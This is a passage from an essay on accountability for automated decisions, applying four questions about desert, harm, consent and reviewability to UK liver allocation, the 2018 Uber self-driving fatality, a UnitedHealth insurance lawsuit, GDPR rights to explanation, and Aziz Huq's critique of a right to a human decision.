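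The stakes can't explain this difference, because a missed tumour usually does more harm than an extra month in prison. This is a problem for premise 5, which limits delegation where life is at stake. Something else about a decision must determine how much accountability matters.

### Four questions

Tasioulas is mainly concerned with decisions that evaluate a person's merit, desert or entitlements. If we add what earlier arguments said about rights and consent, we can ask four questions about any automated decision:

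1. Does it judge what a person is due, or only predict a fact?
2. Does it impose harm, or withhold aid?
3. Did the person agree to it?
4. Can a human being review it and give reasons in time?

Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on who reads the scan, but somebody has to decide what a burglar deserves. We should ask whether the whole decision, and not just the software's part in it, involves judging what someone deserves. A program that estimates whether the burglar will offend again only makes a prediction, but if the judge adds a year to his sentence because the estimate is high, the estimate has helped determine what he is due.

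Harm and aid differ because everyone has a claim not to be killed, whereas a claim to be helped usually needs a further basis, such as a contract or a public service. Agreement matters because people can release others from duties, including the duty to explain. The possibility of review has more to do with how easily a loss can be reversed than with how large it is. A hospital can often use the software and still have somebody who answers to the patient if a person can check the result in time to change it.

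### Ranking patients for a liver

In 2018 the United Kingdom began using the Transplant Benefit Score to offer donated livers to adults on the waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the system, expected the score to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. The score combines two statistical models. One predicts how long a patient will survive on the list, and the other predicts how long the same patient will survive after a transplant.

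The score counts only the next five years. Suppose that over those five years a woman of 30 would live 4.2 years on average without a transplant and 4.8 with one, while a man of 62 would live 2.5 years without one and 4.3 with one. Her benefit is 0.6 years and his is 1.8, so he gets the liver. If the operation would eventually give her another 30 years and him another 12, counting more years would reverse the order. The five-year ranking is defensible, since he is more likely to die while waiting. But it depends on a choice about what to count, and making the two models more accurate would not settle that choice.

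In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups say that the scheme's designers stopped at five years because they lacked longer-term data, and that this understates the benefit to younger people. The groups accept that fewer patients now die while waiting. But some wait for years in misery, and one who received a liver at 27 described a secret plan for suicide if life got any worse. The groups also say it is unclear how much weight each factor carries. Attia, Rowe and colleagues had already argued in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023) that patients and doctors need to be able to understand the basis of such decisions.

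The score therefore ranks people's claims to something they all need, as well as predicting facts. Using it also means withholding aid from some of them. When the man gets the liver and the woman dies, nobody has killed her. She had a claim to fair consideration by a public service, though no right to that particular liver. She agreed to join the list, but only because she would probably have died otherwise, so her agreement doesn't release anyone from explaining how the list works.

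Surgeons must use a donated liver within hours, so there is no time to hear from everyone who might want it. But a patient may be on the list for months, which is long enough for someone to check her data and for a committee to defend the formula. At present, patients have little chance to ask for either. A national panel hears appeals from people who don't meet the usual criteria for joining the list, but a successful appeal doesn't raise their priority. In *NLOS*, PSC Support backs a review's recommendations for an appeals process on priority, a tool for calculating scores, and an end to using age as an unadjusted factor. It also complains that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

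These reforms would restore more accountability than having a doctor sign each offer. The woman objects to the five-year limit, and a surgeon who had no part in choosing it could only repeat the rule to her, while the committee could explain why it chose five years or admit that the reason no longer holds.

The score applies to livers donated after brain death, while transplant centres still allocate livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, so the same patient may be considered under both systems. PSC Support says allocation by centres has been a lifeline for some of the patients whom the score disadvantages, because doctors have some scope to help them. A patient can also ask her own doctor why someone else came first. But her chances can then depend on which hospital she attends, which the national score was meant to prevent.

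A hospital service can owe an explanation even when it has wronged nobody. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) gave a written response in a case where no suitable liver came in time for a patient in the most urgent category. It explained that nobody can predict when a suitable liver will become available, and that the shortage of donors had lengthened the wait. Better software could not have helped, because there was no suitable liver to allocate. But a family can at least learn from the explanation that the service didn't pass over their relative for no reason.

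### The safety driver in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one. The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to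 watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety procedures had contributed.

In 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of her death, on undisclosed terms.

Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone. She took blame that might otherwise have reached the company, but she also did something wrong, unlike a corporal who has four seconds to press a button. Herzberg's family could fairly ask her why she wasn't watching, but they could not expect her to explain why Uber had put one person alone in the car for a dull job that required constant attention, or why it had designed software that didn't account for people crossing the road where they often do. People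 at Uber had made those decisions, so there was no responsibility gap in Tempe, but the criminal case dealt with only one of the people involved.

The software's task resembled reading a cancer scan. It had to recognise Herzberg in the road, not judge what she deserved. That is a reason to care most about accuracy, and to accept a driverless car that kills fewer people than human drivers do. But a missed tumour was already in the patient's body, whereas the car brought the danger to Herzberg. She also hadn't agreed to take part in Uber's test. A passenger who chooses a driverless taxi has accepted some of its risks, but a pedestrian can't avoid them without staying at home.

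In a car with no safety driver, nobody can review the decision to brake. That leaves the people who decided earlier that the car was ready for the road to answer for it, and the law has to make sure that someone asks them to.

### An authorised company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns that responsibility before anyone gets hurt. A vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if a company takes legal responsibility for how it drives. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at making such vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't generally be prosecuted for how it drives, but may have to take over if the car gives enough warning. Regulators can fine the company, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. A company that hides or misstates safety information commits an offence, which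 is more serious if somebody dies as a result.

Under a similar law, Herzberg's family would have known from the start which company was accountable for the driving. But Vasquez's position might have been much the same, because the Act protects people using authorised cars, and she was employed to supervise a test car.

A company can be accountable to a regulator without being accountable to the family. The Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents in order to reduce future risks, not to establish blame. An earlier law, from 2018, makes the insurer pay victims first and recover the money later from whoever was responsible, which is close to no-fault compensation and has the same shortcoming. In England and Wales, the family's best chance of an answer may be a coroner's inquest, where close relatives can question the witnesses. If the coroner called the engineer who approved the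 braking software, a widow could ask him why he had thought it was safe. Even if his reasons were good, she would have an answer from the person who made the decision, which compensation could not give the widow at the automated checkpoint.

He couldn't give her the kind of explanation for the car's failure to stop for her husband that a driver could give for looking away. But a driver who doesn't see a pedestrian in the dark often can't say much more than "I didn't see him". The loss is smaller here than at the checkpoint, where a human would have judged her husband to be a threat and decided to shoot him.

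### Nineteen days of rehabilitation

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation under Medicare Advantage, a privately run alternative to the American public insurance for older people. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other customers are suing UnitedHealth. They allege that it used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying, and that some patients got worse or died as a result.

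The program compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care he will need. If the insurer stops paying on the estimated day, it is using that prediction to decide what his contract entitles him to. But a spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth business, has said that the tool isn't used to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

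An insurer that refuses to pay withholds aid, but Lokken, unlike the patient waiting for a liver, had bought a right to that aid. His agreement is also a reason not to automate the decision. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records that the policy said the company's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The court dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them, but it let the customers argue that the company had broken this promise.

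Lokken's broken ankle also left time for a doctor to examine him before the payments stopped, whereas a car has only seconds to brake. The answers to all four questions therefore favour a human decision, or at least a person who can change the decision. The dignity argument seems to fit this case better than it fits the weapons or car cases.

American law gives these patients a four-level appeals process. The customers say the company made it useless by sending a new refusal whenever a patient won, and by paying the few claims that neared the end of the process so that none reached a court. The court had to assume at that stage that these allegations were true, though it hasn't found that they are, and it let the customers sue without finishing their appeals.

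The best-known figure in the complaint is that patients won about 90 per cent of their appeals. Only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and they may have had the strongest cases, so the figure doesn't show that 90 per cent of refusals were wrong. Potter reports that in 2023 all Medicare Advantage insurers, whether or not they used algorithms, refused 3.2 million requests. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of those refusals, and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. That means roughly 384,000 appeals and at least 307,000 reversals, or nearly one refusal in ten. Patients didn't appeal the other 2.8 million refusals, so a company can correct most of the mistakes that people challenge and still leave most of its mistakes in place.

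Human staff don't guarantee a real review either. Potter cites internal documents showing that naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the program, set a target in 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Employees who missed the target risked discipline. A care coordinator could sympathise with the patient's daughter, but could hardly act on anything she said.

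In March 2026 the customers won access to much of the information they wanted. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how the program works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also name the program's developers and the members of the internal board that reviews the company's use of AI. It can withhold the source code, the data and the rules and medical guidelines behind the program. The names may matter more for accountability than the code, since a lawyer can question a board member under oath about why she approved the program. The rules might have been more useful for showing that the program was wrong about Lokken in particular.

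The court has not yet decided whether the program made coverage decisions at all. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the customers until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, about five years after the insurer stopped paying for Lokken's care. Any answer his family gets will come too late to have changed his treatment.

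### Rights to an explanation and to human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person explicitly consents. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still insist on human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

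Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies are tempted to add a person who does nothing. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whom Uber had removed from its app after software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a different argument from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which said that it only calculated scores and that banks decided whom to lend to. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning would make it harder for a European insurer to argue that its software only makes predictions.

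People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers long disagreed about whether this includes an explanation of a particular decision. In 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data to reach its result. Giving her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, though telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh its interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

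Such an explanation provides information but not yet an answer. Suppose a patient learns that she would have received a liver if she had been ten years older. She now knows how her age affected her score, but nobody has told her why it should count that way or considered her objection. The right to contest a decision comes closer to what the dignity argument requires, because a person has to listen to her reasons and may have to admit a mistake. It restores answerability only if that person can change the result and has to reply to what she said.

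The regulation also doesn't protect the data of people who have died, although individual countries may choose to. A patient can demand an explanation while she is ill, but if the decision kills her, her husband can't use that right to ask about it. He needs an inquest, a lawsuit or a law that gives relatives their own right to an explanation.

Tasioulas suggests disclosure and human override as ways to reduce the loss, and adds that employers might have people read a random sample of job applications. Sampling is a good way to find errors in the software, but if a recruiter reads one application in twenty, no person reads the other nineteen. Whatever consideration applicants are owed, each is owed it individually, so reading one person's application doesn't give it to the others.

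### Huq's doubts about a human decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks the demand for a human decision-maker is often misplaced. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines several possible grounds for a general right to one, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and concludes that none justifies it. Machines are sometimes more accurate than officials, whose reasoning can be just as hard to inspect. He would usually prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

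Huq is right that a human decision can be worse in every way that matters to the person affected. A tired clerk who refuses a claim in a second and gives no reason shows the patient no more respect than a program does. Potter reports that another American insurer, Cigna, faces a lawsuit alleging that its doctors refused claims in batches at about that speed.

But good calibration doesn't protect every individual. Suppose a program predicts that each of 1,000 patients will need 20 days of rehabilitation, but half need 10 days and half need 30. The average is right, yet if care ends on day 20, 500 people lose ten days they needed. A better program would separate the two groups, but some patients will always differ from the people they resemble in the data. Someone has to notice when such a patient still can't stand up, and have the authority to extend their care.

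That person need not have made the original decision. Huq's doubts therefore count against requiring a human to decide every claim, but much less against a right to have a human reconsider the decision and give reasons. His own proposal also depends on people who can answer for a program, because if a patient sues over a badly calibrated one, the company will have to send somebody to defend it.
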